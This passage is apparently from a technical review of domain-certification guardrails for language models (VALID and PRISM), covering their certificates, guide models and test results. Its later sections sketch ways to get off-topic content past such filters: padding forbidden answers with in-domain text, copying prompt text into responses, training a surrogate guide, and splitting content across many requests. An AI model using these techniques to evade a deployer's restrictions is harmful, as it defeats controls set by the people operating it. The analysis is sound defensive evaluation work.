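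| 10⁻²⁰ | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 31.0% / 67.2% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 66% / 100% | 68% / 99% | 0% / 0.01% |

In the first two domains, every text has a certificate below 10⁻²⁰, whether or not it is on the subject, so a figure of 10⁻¹⁰ does not distinguish in-domain from off-domain text. The medical answers are shorter, and their certificates separate the two groups to some extent. The off-domain answers in that test were shorter than the in-domain ones, which weakened their certificates, and the separation improved when the researchers matched the lengths.

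**Comparison with the general model.** The constriction ratio is a better measure. It divides L's probability for a text by the text's certificate. It should use L's highest probability over all prompts, but nobody can compute that, so Emde and colleagues used the probability after the text's ordinary prompt. This makes VALID look less effective than it is. For the medical test, the median ratio was about 10²⁴ at 10% false rejections, and 99% of off-domain answers had a ratio above 10⁶. As a detector, VALID did best at k = 5.35, where it rejected 99% of off-domain answers and 1% of in-domain ones.

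Those answers came from existing datasets. In use, the system judges responses that L writes, and an appendix on the size of the guide reports results for such responses:

| False rejections | Ratio at the 10th percentile | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻¹⁹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁸ | 10³³ |
| 20% | 10³ | 10⁵⁰ |

When T is 1, a ratio below 1 means L's probability is under the limit, so the system accepts the response. The figures therefore imply that VALID accepted at least half of L's off-domain responses at 1% false rejections, and at least a tenth of them at 10%. Emde and colleagues say the results on generated responses agree with those on dataset answers, and that dividing by length makes the two groups linearly separable. That is hard to reconcile with the table. VALID can still separate most of L's responses, but only by falsely rejecting noticeably more answers than the 1% in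 the dataset test.

The same appendix compares guides of 27, 60 and 184 million parameters. The smallest was clearly worse, often by about ten orders of magnitude in the ratio. The 60-million-parameter guide had slightly better median ratios than the largest at most settings, perhaps because the largest overfitted the limited training data.

To set a domain certificate, a deployer would normally pick an acceptable ε and then choose k so that every response in the test set D_F has a certificate below ε. In the medical test, a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ came with a false rejection rate of 15% at T = 1. Most individual responses had much stronger certificates, of 10⁻¹⁰, but the domain certificate has to hold for the worst response too. At a 10% false rejection rate, 0.3% of off-domain answers in the workshop version still had certificates above 10⁻⁵.

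Allowing five tries roughly halved the false rejections when k was above 2, and weakened the certificate only by a factor of five. If every legitimate question had the same 15% chance of rejection on each try, all five tries would fail less than 0.01% of the time. The actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that the system rejects almost any answer to certain questions, however many tries are allowed. Extra tries also stop helping if L is nearly deterministic, because it then proposes the same response again.

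The researchers also measured how many medical questions the system could still answer under a certificate. A question counted as correct only if L picked the right option (yes, no or maybe) and the system accepted the dataset's written answer.

| Domain certificate | Score on PubMedQA |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

At 10⁻⁵ the system lost about 9% of the questions that L had right, and at 10⁻¹⁰ about 35%. The written answers came from the same source as the guide's training data, so this was a favourable test. On medical and related questions from MMLU, a general knowledge examination, the score was 37.1% with a domain certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers say an earlier version of the paper reported wrong results for this test. The guide was trained only on text about medical research, and it rated many examination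 answers as off-domain. Training it on similar questions might fix this, but Emde and colleagues haven't tried it. A health service would need training data that cover the full range of its patients' questions.

### One response, a thousand responses and a whole subject

Emde and colleagues set a target of 10⁻⁹ for a system that receives ten requests per second, though they used 10⁻⁸ in the workshop version. Such a system receives about 315 million requests per year, and the table shows how many forbidden responses each certificate allows per year if all of them are attacks.

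| Domain certificate | One particular response | Any of 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,150 | 3.15 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 | 3,150 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 | 315 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0003 | 0.3 |

To limit a set of a thousand forbidden responses to one occurrence a year in total, the deployer would need a certificate of about 3 × 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹. The 10⁻⁵ certificate, which had a 15% false rejection rate in the medical test, would allow one particular response almost nine times a day.

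The right-hand column assumes that all thousand responses are as weakly certified as the worst one. A deployer can get a tighter bound by adding up the individual atomic certificates. If three responses have certificates of 10⁻⁵ and the other 997 have 10⁻¹⁰, the total allows about 9,500 forbidden responses a year instead of 3.15 million. The sum still covers only those exact texts, not rewordings.

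The theorem can also give a limit for the whole subject. Let F_N be the set of all forbidden responses with N tokens. The probability that the system returns any of them is the sum of their individual probabilities, and the theorem applies to each one. For every prompt x,

M(F_N | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(F_N),

where G(F_N) is the guide's total probability for these responses. In other words, it is how often the guide would produce a forbidden response of that length if it wrote freely, without a prompt. Adding the limits for all lengths covers all of F.

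This limit can be very weak even when every atomic certificate looks strong. Suppose some prompt leaves L with 25 equally likely choices for each of ten tokens, and all 10¹⁴ or so resulting texts are forbidden. L gives each token probability 0.04 and the guide gives it 0.01. The log ratio is exactly 2 per token, so the system accepts every text at k = 2. Each text appears only about once in 10¹⁴ requests, consistent with its certificate, but every request gets a forbidden response. The guide's total probability for these texts is about one in a million, and multiplying it by 2²⁰ gives a limit of 1.

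This example is extreme because tax advice seldom leaves a writer 25 equally good choices at every word. With a larger k, fewer choices are enough. At k = 5.35, two or three per token would be enough if the guide still assigned each token a probability of 0.01. The medical guide presumably assigned most off-domain tokens a lower probability, since the system rejected 99% of the off-domain dataset answers at this threshold.

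The deployer could try to estimate G(F_N) without listing F, by sampling many texts from the guide and counting the forbidden ones. But the factor 2^(kN) requires G(F_N) to be extremely small. If n samples contain no forbidden text, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The table shows how many clean samples it would take to bring the limit for one length down to 10⁻⁵, with T = 1.

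| k | Tokens in the response | Largest permitted G(F_N) | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 50 | 8 × 10⁻³⁶ | 4 × 10³⁵ |
| 5.35 | 10 | 8 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10²¹ |

At a billion samples per second, estimating the rate in the last row would take more than 100,000 years, and the middle row would take far longer than the age of the universe. A person or another model would also have to judge whether each sample is forbidden. Missing one forbidden text in a thousand would barely change the estimate, but wrongly flagging one harmless text in a billion would make the first row's estimate about a hundred times too high.

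## Attacks on VALID without access to its guide model

VALID's theorem limits how often any exact response can appear, but its limit for a whole subject is usually too weak to guarantee anything. A health chatbot's ability to keep out tax advice therefore also depends on how hard it is to find prompts that make VALID accept such advice. Emde and colleagues work out in an appendix what an attacker would have to optimise.

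### When a prompt works too well

An attacker who wants the general model L to write a particular response y looks for the prompt x that

maximises L(y | x).

Against the certified system M, with a single try (T = 1), the attacker has to

maximise L(y | x), subject to L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

The added condition restates the acceptance rule. If a prompt violates it, the system always rejects y, so the best attack on L may fail against M.

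Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the response "The cow drinks milk". L is very likely to give this response when asked to repeat the sentence, fairly likely when asked what a cow drinks, and unlikely when asked which animal drinks milk. They give no probabilities, so the ones in the table are invented. Suppose the response has four tokens, k is 2 and the guide model G gives the sentence a probability of 2⁻²⁰. Then no prompt can make M return it more than 2⁸ × 2⁻²⁰ = 1/4,096 of the time.

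| Prompt | Probability under L | Probability under M |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat this sentence | 1/2 | 0 |
| What does a cow drink? | 1/64 | 0 |
| Which animal drinks milk? | 1/8,192 | 1/8,192 |

Only the prompt that makes the sentence least likely works, and even a perfect search could do no more than double its rate.

Emde and colleagues expect M to be harder to attack than L. An attack on M must satisfy an added condition, which usually makes the search harder, and the attacker can't check this condition token by token because it applies to the whole response. L may well be a public model such as Llama-3, but the guide is probably private, so the attacker would have to estimate the likelihood it assigns to the response, which is one of the two terms in the ratio.

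A different procedure would change the attacker's problem. If the system allows several tries, the attacker gains from a prompt that makes L's other responses fail, because L samples again after each failure and may produce y. Emde and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed rule with a random one, which could have the same certificate and might detect off-domain responses better. For example, when L(y | x) is above the limit, the system could accept y with probability 2^(kN) × G(y) / L(y | x) instead of always rejecting it. The request to repeat the cow sentence would then succeed 1/4,096 of the time instead of never. The certificate would be as strong as before, but the attacker could maximise L(y | x) without having to keep it below the limit.

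The discussion above concerns one exact text. An attacker who will take any wording tries to maximize the total probability of all useful responses that the system accepts.

The acceptance rule is easier to analyse in bits. If a model gives a token the probability 1/2^b, the token costs b bits under that model. The system accepts a response if

(average bits per token under G) − (average bits per token under L) ≤ k.

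An attacker can therefore try to make the response less predictable to L or more predictable to G.

### Text that reaches the guide through the response

The guide model, G, never receives the prompt, but it does receive L's response, and L may copy part of the prompt into that response. Emde and colleagues list this among VALID's limitations. Copied text at the start of a response changes G's probabilities for everything that follows. An attacker could search for text that makes G assign a higher probability to the rest of the response, much as the triggers of Wallace and colleagues changed the output of other models.

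The copied text makes acceptance harder, though. L copies almost perfectly, so copied tokens have a surprisal of about 0 bits under L, and each adds its full surprisal under G to the log ratio. Suppose k is 4 and an off-domain answer has 20 tokens with a log ratio of 10 each. The attacker gets L to put five meaningless tokens before the answer, each with a surprisal of 15 bits under G. They add 75 to the log ratio but only 20 to the allowance, which is now 100 for 25 tokens. For the output to be accepted, the answer's own log ratio would have to fall from 200 to 25, or 1.25 per token, so the five tokens would have to make a guide trained on health text predict tax advice almost as well as L does.

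Emde and colleagues reply that G was never trained on the forbidden content, so it is extremely unlikely to produce a coherent, correct and harmful text. This is a good argument against an attack that needs G to predict the forbidden content, but it is weaker if that content is close to the target domain. For instance, the training data of a guide for clinical research probably includes many treatment recommendations, which the clinical research assistant described earlier must not give.

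In VALID, L generates the response and G only scores it, so the argument is also wrong to treat G as the generator. A response can pass even if G assigns a very low probability to every off-domain token, as long as the rest of the text brings the average down.

### Padding an off-domain answer

The threshold applies to the average over the whole response, so in-domain tokens can compensate for off-domain ones. The figures in this example are invented.

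With k = 4 again, 20 tokens of tax advice with a log ratio of 10 each have a total of 200. This exceeds the allowance of 80, so the system rejects the advice. If L writes the same advice along with 40 tokens of ordinary health information, which have a log ratio of 1 each, the total rises to 240. The allowance for 60 tokens is also 240, so the system accepts the response.

If L gives every token a probability of 1/2, any particular 60-token response has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰. At ten requests per second, it would appear about once in 3.7 billion years. But with two equally likely choices at each of the 60 positions, L can produce 2⁶⁰ different responses. If all of them contain usable tax advice and have the same log ratio, every request gets tax advice.

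Emde and colleagues point out that the certificate holds under any attack, and it holds here. It can even become stronger as the advice gets past VALID. The table compares the advice alone with two versions, padded with predictable or more varied health text.

| | Advice alone | Predictable padding | Varied padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| L's probability per health token | – | 1/2 | 1/16 |
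| G's probability per health token | – | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Log ratio | 200 | 240 | 240 |
| Allowance | 80 | 240 | 240 |
| Decision | reject | accept | accept |
| Atomic certificate | 7 × 10⁻⁴³ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |

With varied padding, the certificate is about a trillion times stronger than for the advice alone, yet the system accepts the response. The certified limit on the response's probability fell only because any exact wording of a long, varied text is improbable. The varied-padding column may be the more realistic one, because at a 10% false rejection rate, about 60% of the in-domain medical answers had certificates of 10⁻¹⁰ or less, which is only possible if they average more than k bits per token under G.

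The amount of padding an attacker needs follows from the rule. For n off-domain tokens with a log ratio of r each, and padding with a log ratio of s each, the number of padding tokens is

n × (r − k) / (k − s).

With n = 20, r = 10 and s = 1, this gives:

| Threshold k | Padding tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 160 |
| 4 | 40 |
| 5.35 (best detection in the medical test) | 22 |

A lower threshold k requires more padding, and if k is at or below s, no amount is enough. But the deployer can't lower k that far without rejecting too many in-domain answers. At a 10% false rejection rate, nine out of ten in-domain answers have an average log ratio of k or less, so padding can still work at any usable threshold.

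A real attack could still fail if L doesn't write the mixed text reliably, or if the health information it writes for an unusual prompt has a higher log ratio than its normal answers. The attacker can't avoid a higher log ratio by dictating the health text. L gives copied tokens a probability close to 1, so their log ratio is about equal to their negative log probability under G. For the varied padding in the example, that would be 5 bits per token, above the allowance of 4.

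A deployer could apply the threshold to every stretch of 20 tokens as well as to the whole response. The certificate would remain valid, because the proof still works if the system rejects more responses. The extra check would catch advice that L writes in one block, so the attacker would have to mix the advice more finely with the padding. It would probably reject more good answers too, because a short stretch has less text to offset a rare drug name.

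For future work, Emde and colleagues suggest replacing k × N with a more complex, learned function of length. A threshold that grew more slowly than the length would leave less room for padding but would be stricter on long answers.

The published tests don't show how VALID handles mixed responses. For the medical test, Emde and colleagues removed forbidden answers that were not clearly off-domain, such as "10 million people every year", which could answer a question about geography or a disease. They also concentrated on responses of at least ten tokens to avoid ambiguous cases. Excluding ambiguous answers is reasonable for measuring detection, since they have no correct label, but an attacker would look for them.

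### What a secret guide is worth

Emde and colleagues also argue that an attacker has little information to work with. The attacker can find out whether a response passed but can't see G's weights, its outputs or the likelihoods it assigns. This makes a search harder, because VALID gives the same refusal whether an attempt nearly passed or was far off. In the earlier example of a search that took 400 trials, every trial returned a score, so the attacker could tell the difference.

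An attacker can recover some of that information by sending the same prompt repeatedly. L samples its responses, so a prompt may pass on one request and fail on the next. If one version of a prompt passes 3 times in 100 and another passes 12 times, the second is probably better, and a search can use this pass rate in place of a score. At 100 requests per trial, the 400 trials require 40,000 requests, and early in the search, nearly all of them fail. A deployer who monitors refusals would have a good chance of noticing.

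An attacker with a surrogate guide could do most of this work in private. Training one for the medical system is quick, and the necessary information and materials are public. Emde and colleagues describe the guide's design and training, PubMedQA is a published dataset, and Llama-3, which wrote the rest of the training answers, is available to download. With a similar guide, the attacker could calculate both terms of the ratio and send the chatbot only the most promising prompts.

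The surrogate doesn't have to be exact, because an attacker can allow for its errors with more padding. In the example with k = 4, suppose the surrogate underestimates the log ratio by up to a certain amount per token. The attacker then aims for a threshold that is lower by that amount:

| Largest error per token | Padding tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 40 |
| 1 bit | 70 |
| 2 bits | 160 |
| 3 bits | no amount is sure to work |

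Nobody seems to have measured how large the error would be. The two larger of the three medical guides described earlier had similar median constriction ratios, but they could still disagree about individual texts, and Emde and colleagues didn't compare them text by text.

A guide trained on a health service's private patient questions would be harder to copy. An attacker could still train on public health text, or on answers collected from the service's chatbot, which have all passed the guide's check. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, imitating a model's harmless responses was enough to make attacks transfer better, though those attacks targeted refusals rather than likelihoods.

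Keeping the guide model secret does not strengthen VALID's certificate, but it forces the attacker to search for adversarial inputs by querying the deployer's system, where the deployer can limit and inspect requests. This protection lasts only until someone builds a good surrogate for the guide model, and the deployer may never learn that one exists.

Emde and colleagues ran no attack on M, and a brief search found no published attack on VALID by anyone else. The estimates above are therefore untested, as is the researchers' expectation that M is harder to attack than L.

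### Attacks spread over many requests

The closest published attack targets CP-k, the copyright method that inspired VALID. *VA3* (Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, 2023) applies the attack to a text-to-image model. The attacker sends many requests and keeps the picture most similar to a copyrighted one.

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen reports that repeated requests raised the success rate from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the picture's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when prompts were optimised using white-box access. Cohen considers this strong evidence of weaknesses in CP-k, but points out that Li and colleagues changed the algorithm. They generated many pictures and accepted a fixed share of them, such as the 5% with the lowest ratios, instead of fixing the threshold k. Some pictures therefore passed even if every ratio was high.

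The result is only weak evidence about VALID, because VALID can reject everything L proposes and its guide model doesn't read the prompt. Repeated requests matter because each certificate covers a single request, but Emde and colleagues' target of 10⁻⁹ already allows for a year of requests.

Cohen also proves two results about near access-freeness, the guarantee behind the copyright method. One concerns the CP algorithm, which combines two models by taking the smaller of their probabilities for each output and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one model has stored a novel and always returns it when the prompt describes the plot, while the other gives the novel a probability of one in a million. The smaller probability is one in a million for the novel and 0 for everything else, so rescaling gives the novel probability 1. A plot summary containing no protected text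 therefore retrieves the whole book.

VALID avoids this because it stops after T tries. If it kept trying until a response passed, it would in effect rescale the probabilities too. If only one proposal in a million passed for a prompt, every accepted response would become a million times as likely as it is under L. With T = 5, a response can become at most five times as likely. A deployer who removed the limit to avoid refusing users would lose the certificate.

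The other result is closer to VALID, because it assumes a fixed limit k that holds for every prompt. Cohen compares a model with a harmless one that only flips fair coins. With k = 4, each output is a string of four bits, and the coins give every string a probability of 1/16. A model that always returns the next four bits of a secret text gives one string a probability of 1, which is exactly 2⁴ times as much and so within the limit. Extracting a text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes 2,000 requests. A smaller k only slows the extraction. At k = 0.1, each output is a single bit that is correct about 54% of the time, and a majority vote over roughly a thousand requests identifies that bit with 99% confidence.

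Cohen doesn't discuss VALID, but the argument seems to carry over, because VALID gives every new response a fresh allowance. The user would need responses that are likely under the guide model and get their meaning from the question, such as "yes", "no" or "once a year", which comes from Emde and colleagues' tax example. Cutting tax advice into short pieces would not be enough, since on average the pieces would have the same log ratio per token as the whole. But someone who asks a health chatbot a long series of yes-or-no questions about tax could assemble the advice from answers that VALID accepts, none of which would need to be in the forbidden set F.

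If L always responds to a certain prompt with a health text that has probability 2^(−kN) under G, the log ratio is exactly k × N and the system accepts the text. The choice of text can convey up to k × N bits about something else, which is 240 bits for 60 tokens at k = 4. Unlike Cohen's leaking model, a chatbot is not built to leak, but a capable one follows instructions, so a user might be able to supply a code in the prompt.

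Cohen proposes judging a copyright method by what the user ends up with after the whole exchange, a standard that would also suit a chatbot. But Cohen's guarantee protects only "blameless" users, who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it, while a domain certificate has to hold against users who are trying to break it. For a whole exchange, VALID limits the probability of any exact series of responses to the product of their atomic certificates, whatever prompts the user sends. Like the certificate for a single response, this limit covers only the exact wording.

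## PRISM, which replaces the guide with a trained classifier

VALID's results depend heavily on its guide, a small model trained only on text from the target domain. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) build the guide from a language model already trained on a broad range of text. (A different Zhang led the earlier study of fine-tuned models as detectors.) Their method, PRISM, keeps VALID's acceptance rule and changes only the guide. In the version that does best on most of their tests, the guide is a classifier that gives each response a single score.

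Most organisations have little specialist text, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a guide trained from scratch on so little learns the domain's style and vocabulary but not much of its meaning. To test this, they trained VALID guides on 5,000 to 20,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with the guide released by Emde and colleagues, which was trained on about 200,000. The extra data hardly improved the AUC on responses written by the general model L, which was 0.948 with 5,000 examples, 0.966 with 15,000 and 0.959 with 200,000. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training a language model from scratch takes far more text than this. The comparison isn't a clean test of the amount of data, though, because they don't specify whether the released guide had gone through its second round of training, on L's own answers.

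### Four ways to train the guide

PRISM starts from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. Without further training, this model is useless as a guide because it predicts tax advice as readily as health advice. Its AUC on dataset answers was 0.286, so the likelihood ratio usually gave off-domain answers higher medical scores than medical answers.

PRISM therefore needs off-domain training examples, which VALID's guide does not use. Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 medical questions and answers and about 20,000 off-domain ones. The off-domain examples came from SQuAD, users' conversations with ChatGPT (ShareGPT), and a collection written by a Llama model (Magpie). They tried four training objectives.

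**Gradient ascent (PRISM-GA)** keeps the guide as a language model and minimises

−(average of log G(y) over in-domain texts) + (average of log G(y) over off-domain texts).

The first term is the ordinary language-modeling loss, and the second lowers the probability of off-domain texts. The second term has no lower bound, because halving the probability of an off-domain text always reduces the loss by the same amount, however small the probability already is.

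**Binary classification (PRISM-BC)** replaces the model's next-token predictions with a single number s(y), called a logit. The predicted probability that the response y is in-domain is σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training minimises −log σ(s) for in-domain texts and −log (1 − σ(s)) for off-domain ones. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the first logarithm, presumably by mistake.) With this loss, the pressure to lower s for an off-domain text is proportional to σ(s), so it fades as the classifier improves, falling by a factor of about 11,000 between s = 0 and s = −10.

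**Negative preference optimisation (PRISM-NPO)** also lowers the probability of off-domain texts, but measures it relative to a reference model to stop the guide from drifting too far. With the setting used in the main tests, the training pressure to lower a text's probability further drops to 0.2% of its initial value once the text is 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than under the reference model.

**Direct preference optimisation (PRISM-DPO)** pairs random in-domain and off-domain texts and trains the guide to favour the in-domain one. It uses a reference model too, and its training signal also weakens as the guide learns this preference.

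The constriction ratio, which compares L's probability for a response with the certificate, reflects this difference. The median log ratio on off-domain dataset answers was 14,997 for gradient ascent, 94 for NPO and 48 for DPO. (The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm.) Weakening the reference model's influence in DPO by a factor of 100 raised the median to 892 but also raised false rejections from 1.6% to 3.7%.

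### How the classifier's score enters the rule

VALID's rule compares log L(y | x) with log G(y), but a classifier produces a logit, which isn't the probability of a text and can be negative. The PRISM paper doesn't explain what takes the place of G(y), and its appendix on the algorithm only repeats VALID's rule.

The thresholds in another appendix offer a clue. In one test, PRISM-BC used k = 12.8 and rejected every off-domain response. Since L(y | x) is at most 1, rejecting a 100-token response at this threshold requires log G(y) to be below −1,280. If G(y) were σ(s), the logit would have to be below about −890, and training provides almost no pressure to go that far. If the logit instead counts once per token, so that log G(y) = N × s(y), it only has to be below −12.8, which is much more plausible. The rule would then be:

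accept y if log L(y | x) ≤ (k + s(y)) × N,

and the atomic certificate would be 2^((k + s(y)) × N) × T.

If this reading is right, L has little influence on the decision, and PRISM-BC behaves almost like a simple filter on the logit. A log probability is never above 0, so a response with s(y) ≥ −k always passes. If s(y) is 10 below −k, the response passes only when L gives its tokens an average probability of 1/1,024 or less, and L would hardly ever generate such a response.

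### Detection on known and unseen subjects

The main test used 1,000 examples from the same sources as the training data. It covered both the answers in the datasets and the answers L wrote to the same questions.

| Guide | Dataset answers: in-domain refused | Dataset answers: off-domain caught | L's answers: in-domain refused | L's answers: off-domain caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, untuned | 3.1% | 19.6% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
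| VALID, 200,000 examples | 2.7% | 92.4% | 9.4% | 90.5% |
| PRISM-GA | 1.6% | 96.8% | 3.1% | 97.6% |
| PRISM-BC | 0.1% | 100% | 8.6% | 98.5% |

The last two columns are closer to real use. There the classifier rejects nearly as many good answers as VALID does, and its AUC of 0.983 is the lowest of the four PRISM versions, though still above VALID's 0.959. This may be because about a third of the off-domain training examples came from a Llama model, while the medical ones came from published research. The classifier may have learned to treat signs of Llama's writing as evidence that a response is off-domain.

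Zhang and colleagues tested on unseen data from two large collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, after removing medical conversations. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of off-domain responses caught with the share of rejections that were correct. PRISM-BC scored 0.994 on both collections, while VALID scored 0.916 on LMSYS and 0.968 on WildChat. However, both collections are fairly similar to PRISM's training data, which included conversations with ChatGPT.

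The method also worked outside medicine. With Shakespeare as the target domain, PRISM-BC had an F1 score of 1.000, compared with 0.968 for VALID. Replacing Llama-3.2 with Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters) made little difference to PRISM-BC but raised PRISM-GA's false rejections to 10.4%.

### Disguised sums and false explanations

Two tests used off-domain or wrong responses made to look medical. In the first, a Llama model wrote 100 mathematics questions as medical stories. VALID rejected 86% of them and had an AUC of 0.914, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that these questions easily trick it. Its F1 score was only 0.482, mainly because the test seems to have had ten times as many in-domain examples as off-domain ones, so VALID's false rejections outnumbered its correct ones. PRISM-BC made no mistakes in this test, but some of the questions were dosage calculations, which a health service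 might want its chatbot to answer.

For the second test, the researchers reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had a Llama model write convincing explanations for the wrong answers.

| Guide | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, untuned | 0.724 | 0.841 |
| VALID, 200,000 examples | 0.637 | 0.801 |
| PRISM-GA | 0.719 | 0.835 |
| PRISM-DPO | 0.717 | 0.860 |
| PRISM-BC | 0.799 | 0.924 |

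Differences in writing style could explain the result more simply, though Zhang and colleagues take it as evidence that pretrained guides understand more of the content. If the true explanations were the original ones from PubMedQA, people wrote all of them and a Llama model wrote all the false ones, so a guide could separate them by style. The untuned model's AUC of 0.841 also suggests this, since a model with 1 billion parameters is unlikely to know that much about the findings of medical research. A fairer test would have the same Llama model write the true explanations too, but the paper doesn't mention such a test.

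### Certified accuracy and the choice of test set

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test of accuracy on PubMedQA under a certificate. Their results for VALID are far below those Emde and colleagues published.

| Guide | No certificate | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, as published | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, retested | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
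| PRISM-NPO | 72.5% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM-DPO | 72.5% | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Both studies used a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters as the general model L, and its uncertified scores were almost the same, so L doesn't explain the gap. A likelier cause is the test set D_F. The domain certificate is the worst atomic certificate in D_F, so adding a text to D_F can weaken it but never strengthen it. Emde and colleagues used non-medical SQuAD answers with at least ten tokens, but Zhang and colleagues don't state which D_F they used for this table.

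To certify a given ε with T = 1, the deployer has to set k no higher than the smallest value, over all texts in D_F, of

(bits per token under G) − log (1/ε) / N.

For ε = 10⁻⁵, log (1/ε) is 16.6 bits. A short text spreads those bits over few tokens and forces k down a long way. The table shows the highest permitted k for three invented texts, each with 8 bits per token under the guide:

| Length of text | Highest k for ε = 10⁻⁵ | Highest k for ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
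|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 2.5 | −3.1 |
| 10 tokens | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 200 tokens | 7.9 | 7.8 |

At k = −3.1 the system accepts a response only if the guide finds it much more likely than L does, so it would refuse nearly everything. A three-token reply in D_F could therefore cause a drop like VALID's, from 31.8% to 0.4%, while a 200-token text would barely change the score between the two levels. PRISM's data preparation removed SQuAD answers shorter than ten tokens, but the paper mentions no minimum for the chatbot conversations. Mislabelled text could have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues used a VALID model to filter medical responses out of the Magpie collection and say that some may remain. If D_F included one of those medical responses, k would have to be low enough to give it a strong certificate too.

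The paper's other tests also suggest that the certificate depends heavily on D_F:

| Off-domain test set | False rejections with VALID's 200,000-example guide |
|---|---|
| Non-medical SQuAD answers (Emde and colleagues) | 15% for ε = 10⁻⁵ |
| Mathematics in medical stories | at least 30% for any ε below 1 |
| LMSYS conversations | over 50% for any ε below 1 |

D_F probably explains much of the gap, though the unknown version of the guide could also contribute. A certificate of 10⁻⁵ means little unless the deployer also publishes D_F.

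The comparison gave PRISM an advantage even if it used the same D_F for every guide. If D_F came from the main test, PRISM had trained on thousands of texts from the same sources, while VALID had trained on none. On the LMSYS conversations, which neither had trained on, PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC were still the only guides to achieve a certificate below 1 with fewer than 20% false rejections, and only PRISM-BC did so with fewer than 5%.

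### What a classifier's certificate is worth

PRISM-BC loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 10⁻⁵ and nothing more at 10⁻¹⁰. Its certificates are valid, because VALID's proof never uses the fact that the guide's probabilities add up to 1. Take any positive score h(y) that doesn't depend on the prompt, and accept y only if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × h(y). Then, by the same two cases as before,

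M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × h(y) for every prompt x.

But the proof works equally well for useless scores. Suppose a deployer stores the 1,000 responses in D_F and refuses only those. No prompt can make the system return any of them, so its domain certificate on D_F is 0, better than anything VALID or PRISM achieved. It refuses no good answers and would keep the full 72.5% on PubMedQA, but a user could still get tax advice by asking for it in slightly different words.

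Any fixed filter that reads only the response has certificates of this kind. If it rejects a response, the limit for that response is 0 under every prompt. If it accepts the response, the only limit is one proved for L, and nobody has proved one below 1. The domain certificate is then 0 if the filter rejects everything in D_F and 1 if it misses a single response, so it gives no information beyond whether the filter's accuracy on D_F was perfect.

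PRISM-BC comes close to this. Suppose every text has 20 tokens, good answers have a logit of +10, forbidden ones have −10, and k is 0. The certificate for each forbidden text is 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If the deployer multiplies every logit by ten, the certificate becomes about 10⁻⁶⁰², but the system makes practically the same decisions. ε therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale and can't measure how well the system keeps to its subject.

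If a classifier rejects all 1,000 texts in a random sample, we can say with 95% confidence that it would fail to reject fewer than about 0.3% of texts from the same source. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) develops similar guarantees for learned judges. Both kinds of guarantee hold only if the data in use follow the same distribution as the sample.

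A probability model can't rescale its scores freely, because they must add up to 1 across all texts. This limits how many texts can have a certificate of 1 or more, which is too high to be a useful limit. With T = 1, each such text needs a guide probability of at least 2^(−kN), so there can be at most 2^(kN) of them at length N. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and k = 4, that is at most about 10²⁴ of the roughly 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. A classifier's scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so it can give a high score to every forbidden text outside D_F without changing the certificate on D_F.

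The budget is a weak protection, since 10²⁴ texts could include any tax advice a user might want. It helps mainly during training. When VALID's guide learns to assign more probability to health text, the probability of all other text has to fall, including text on subjects nobody thought to collect examples of. A classifier learns only from its examples, and its score for text unlike any of them could be anything. Hein and colleagues found that image classifiers could be extremely confident about inputs unlike their training data.

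PRISM-GA is still a probability model, but its thresholds can make the budget meaningless. In two of the appendix tests, k was 149.2 and 98.5. Llama-3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so random guessing would give each token about 17 bits. At k = 149.2, the system rejects a response only if the guide gives its tokens an average of more than 149 bits, making them far less likely than they would be under random guessing. It accepts any text whose probability training hasn't lowered that far. PRISM-GA separated the two groups of texts almost perfectly in these tests, so a much lower k might have worked as well.

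A deployer could keep both advantages by multiplying the two scores. If G is a probability model and σ(s(y)) is the classifier's probability that y is in-domain, the product G(y) × σ(s(y)) is never larger than G(y). Its sum over all texts therefore stays at or below 1, and at the same k every certificate is at least as strong as with G alone. The combination would cause more false rejections. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it.

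### Responses optimised against the classifier

None of the PRISM tests used responses optimised against its guide. The off-domain texts came from existing collections, from L's answers to ordinary questions, or from a Llama model that received no feedback from the guide. The results therefore measure average accuracy, which gives little information about the worst case.

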